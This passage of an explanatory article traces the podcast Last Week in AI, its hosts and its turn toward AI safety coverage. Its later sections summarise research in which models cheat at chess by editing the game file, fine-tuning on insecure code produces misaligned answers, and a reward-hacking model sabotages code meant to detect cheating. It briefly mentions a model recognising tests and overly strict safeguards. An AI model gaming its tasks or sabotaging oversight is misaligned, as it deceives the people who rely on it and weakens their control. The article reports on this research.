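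She also worked directly on alignment. A copy of her career history on Stackforce's *Sharon Zhou, PhD* lists her as head of AI research and adviser at the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit, from January 2022 to January 2023. There she wrote code with early OpenAI language models for agents that would gather people's preferences and align models to them. In Turing Post's 2025 interview *Sharon Zhou on AI Hallucinations, Agents Hype, and Giving Developers the Keys*, she recalled leading research at a nonprofit for aligning language models "probably around 2020-2021". If this was the same job, the dates conflict. Those in the career history are probably closer, though almost every entry there begins and ends in January, so the months are unreliable. By those dates, she was working on alignment while still co-hosting the podcast.

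The AI Objectives Institute was also interested in the far future. When the Future of Life Institute recommended a $500,000 grant for two of its projects, the funder's summary in *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) mentioned "post-singularity outcomes", meaning what happens after AI far surpasses people. Zhou may have shared that interest, but people also work on alignment for more immediate reasons, such as making a model follow instructions. She told Turing Post that she co-founded her company, Lamini, because she wanted more people to be able to "define safety" and steer the models, instead of leaving this to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

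## The change of co-host and Zhou's return in 2025

By the summer of 2022 the podcast was struggling to keep to its weekly schedule. In June a new episode came out every nine or ten days. The episodes of 20 July and 5 August both carried news that was two weeks old, which Last Week in AI (2022) blamed on editing delays. On 23 August and again on 3 September, it apologised for the lack of consistent releases, saying "we've been really busy". Episode 108 followed a week later. Episode 109 came out 33 days after that, on 13 October, and the next episode nearly four months later.

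Kurenkov edited the podcast, so the editing delays don't show that Zhou was already leaving. The notes to episode 109 contain no farewell either. The episode's stories included Tesla's humanoid robot prototype, new video generators from Meta and Google, and OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper.

The show came back on 5 February 2023. According to the notes to Last Week in AI's *#110* (2023), it had returned from a four-month break "with a new co-host" and would resume weekly episodes. The new co-host, whom the notes don't name, was Jeremie Harris. He already knew both hosts from their joint reviews of the year's AI news.

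In May 2024, Kurenkov explained the break when Daliana Liu, a data scientist with a careers podcast, filled in for Harris and interviewed him at the end of the episode. According to a transcript of the episode, he told her that Zhou "had to move on" and that the show paused because there was no co-host. He wasn't sure whether this had happened in 2021 or 2022, but the release dates show which year it was. In his Super Data Science interview the same year, he said Zhou left because of the demands of a startup. Zhou's own account of leaving is not on record.

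Her last regular episode is also uncertain. Last Week in AI (2022) doesn't name the regular hosts in its notes from November 2021 to January 2022 or from June to October 2022. The apologies that autumn use "we", which suggests that Kurenkov still had a co-host, but Zhou could have missed some of the final episodes.

### The show after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, seven weeks into the break. The title of episode 110 included "ChatGPT" three times. Comparing the show before and after the change of host therefore also means comparing AI news before and after ChatGPT.

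Coverage of student cheating is a good example. In October 2022 the show spent 50 seconds on an article about AI making cheating easier. In February 2023 it had two items on ChatGPT in education, one about what teachers should consider and another about a survey suggesting that scores of Stanford students had used the chatbot in their final exams. This coverage would probably have grown under any host.

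Episode 110 also had a segment called "Policy & Societal Impacts". The show had already grouped some of its stories under "Ethics" in October 2021, so the idea wasn't new. The segment covered familiar stories about 4chan users using a voice cloning tool to make celebrities appear to say hateful things, a new US Defense Department policy on when a robot may kill, and driverless cars causing false emergency calls in San Francisco. None of the stories listed in the segment was about human extinction, although Harris had already argued publicly that capable AI could put humanity at risk.

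By late summer 2024 the segment was called "Policy & Safety". In episode 180, as the start times on Skynet Today show, it lasted 20 minutes and 13 seconds:

| Story in episode 180 | Length |
|---|---|
| Changes to a California bill meant to prevent AI disasters | 9:54 |
| Credentials for proving online that one is a real person | 4:30 |
| A study of how to break a model's internal activity into simpler parts | 5:49 |

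Episode 180 spent almost ten minutes on a state bill, whereas New York's law on bias in hiring software got 37 seconds in September 2022. But episodes had also become longer, from about 45 minutes for episode 109 to just over two hours for episode 180. The third story shows a clearer change in subject. It is about interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, which many researchers pursue to detect dangerous behaviour before it causes damage.

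### Harris, Kurenkov and existential risk

Harris came to the show with a professional interest in these dangers. In Last Week in AI's *#202* (2025), he introduced himself as the co-founder of Gladstone AI, which he called an AI national security company. He also tends to expect rapid progress. In that episode, he disputed the idea that GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model with fairly modest improvements, showed that scaling was reaching its limits.

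He made his argument with an analogy to an exam. Someone with 100 hours could spend nearly all of them studying and rush the test, or study for 80 hours and spend 20 on the answers. A base model, trained only to predict text, is like the person who rushes. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so extra computing can improve their answers even after ordinary training has begun to bring smaller gains. Kurenkov mostly agreed, but he thought it was still an open question whether making the models themselves larger would keep improving results.

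Kurenkov and Harris disagreed much more about existential risk. Kurenkov told Liu that they had "opposite views": Harris was very concerned that AI might exterminate humanity, while Kurenkov was very sceptical that people should be very worried about this. Kurenkov considered many other concerns legitimate, including misinformation, scams and people withdrawing from human company into romances with chatbots. He also worried about voice actors, illustrators and copywriters, and found the pace of progress "a little jarring".

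He doubted that there was a real pathway from AI, even at human level, to the deaths of a significant number of people. It is reasonable to ask anyone who predicts catastrophe to show such a pathway. But his doubt doesn't fully answer Harris, whose January 2022 argument was about highly capable systems and could apply to AI well beyond human level.

Kurenkov could imagine AI contributing to a disaster. He told Liu about a short story he had written, set a few decades from now, in which climate change and increasingly automated armies lead to decades of war over resources. All sides keep manufacturing robot soldiers, and the narrator is an AI that writes propaganda. The people in the story are still fighting each other, whereas Harris worried about a loss of control.

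The two hosts set out their disagreement in *AI and Existential Risk*, a special episode of Last Week in AI that contains no news and lasts two hours and 16 minutes. Kurenkov seems to have meant this episode when he told Liu that they had discussed safety and alignment at length in late 2023, though his memory for dates was unreliable in that conversation.

According to the outline, Kurenkov and Harris spent 25 minutes on definitions before turning to possible scenarios, pathways to extinction and the assumptions behind them. They waited until almost an hour in to give their own positions, which took nine and a half minutes, and then held a general debate for 23 minutes. After that they discussed, among other things, whether AI could threaten human existence within five years and whether people could control an artificial general intelligence.

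Near the end they spent over four minutes on outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means giving a system an objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective, since it can do well in training and still learn a different one.

Nothing comparable appears in the listings from Zhou's years. The closest was the January 2022 discussion of power-seeking, when Harris was a guest. Abigail See, a friend of the hosts from the Stanford AI Lab, joined a special episode in November 2021 about teaching AI classes at Stanford.

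Harris probably deserves much of the credit for the special. The case for crediting him with the weekly segment is weaker, because ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, so there was more policy to cover, and the show had more listeners who might want to hear about it. Kurenkov, who remained sceptical about extinction, was still there to argue the other side.

### Episode 201

Zhou came back as a guest host in March 2025. Harris had been away for about three weeks, and Kurenkov often found a guest when his co-host was absent, so she was probably just filling in. She and Kurenkov recorded Last Week in AI's *#201* (2025) on 2 March and released it two days later. Harris was back when Kurenkov recorded the next episode on 7 March.

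Most of the episode was about new products. Zhou and Kurenkov started with GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and xAI's Grok 3, and spent 14 minutes on the three, according to the start times in Last Week in AI (2025). They later covered a test of models on real freelance programming jobs and a Google system meant to collaborate with scientists.

The "Policy & Safety" segment began at 47:32 with two papers on alignment. It went ahead without Harris, which suggests it had become a fixed part of the show, although he may still have helped pick the stories.

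The first paper, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), got three and a half minutes. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of a task in a way its designers didn't intend, like the robot that turned a Lego brick over instead of stacking it. Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, told language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models tried to cheat, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in about 37% of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in about 11%, though nobody had suggested it. Older models, such as GPT-4o, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

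The models had been told to win, and nobody had told them that editing files was forbidden, so the experiment doesn't show any intent to deceive. But it complicates Thorstad's reassurance about modern language models, because a model that knows the rules of chess can still break them when it is losing.

In the second paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

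The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. So the insecure code can't have been enough by itself, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have made the difference. The 20% figure applies only to questions chosen to bring out the behaviour, and the first model still answered most of them acceptably. Even so, few people would have expected training on insecure code to change what a model says about humanity.

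The notes don't include either host's opinion of the papers, but Zhou's comments are on the recording. She had good reason to be interested, because Lamini's business was customising language models and fine-tuning is one of the main ways to do that. If a narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, a company that tests its customised model only on the intended task could miss the problem.

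Later research connected the two subjects. In December 2025 Evan Hubinger and Monte MacDiarmid of Anthropic discussed their work in an interview with Big Technology, *How An AI Model Learned To Be Bad* (2025). They and their colleagues had told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse elsewhere. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, much as the security class had in Betley's experiment.

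This makes specification gaming look more serious than a series of funny accidents. But the researchers in the Anthropic study had deliberately taught the model about the tricks, so the result shows that this can happen in training without measuring how often it does.

### Zhou's work after the show

In March 2023, just after the change of co-host, TensorFlow's *People of AI* (2023) described Zhou as a member of Stanford's computer science faculty when it announced her episode about entrepreneurship. She was chief executive of Lamini when she returned to *Last Week in AI* in 2025. Later that year she and several of her employees moved to the chip company AMD. Lamini had been an early supporter of AMD's Instinct processors, which compete with Nvidia's.

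An AMD spokesperson described the move as a hiring and not an acquisition, according to CRN's *AMD Hires Team Behind Instinct-Boosting AI ISV Lamini*. Zhou became vice president of AI and said she would pursue research and teaching. She still held the post in April 2026, when she appeared on the programme of an industry conference in San Francisco. Her biography in HumanX's *THE AI STAGE TAKES EUROPE* mentions her online courses on fine-tuning and image generation and a Stanford research group of more than 50 people, but not the podcast or her work on alignment.

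In her 2025 interview with Turing Post, Zhou said she wanted more people to "define safety", which is her clearest known statement on the subject from these years. It is about who controls AI, as were her comments in 2020 and 2021 about who gets to enter the field. Letting more people define safety could improve it if users know their own needs better than a distant company does. But if more people can change a model, more people can also damage it, by accident or on purpose, and the fine-tuning experiment shows how little data that can take.

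Her return didn't lead to another change of host. Kurenkov and Harris were still presenting the show in June 2026, when they discussed the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Last Week in AI, 2026). They covered the risks described in the company's report on the model, such as its ability to recognise when it was being tested, and complaints that its safeguards were too strict.
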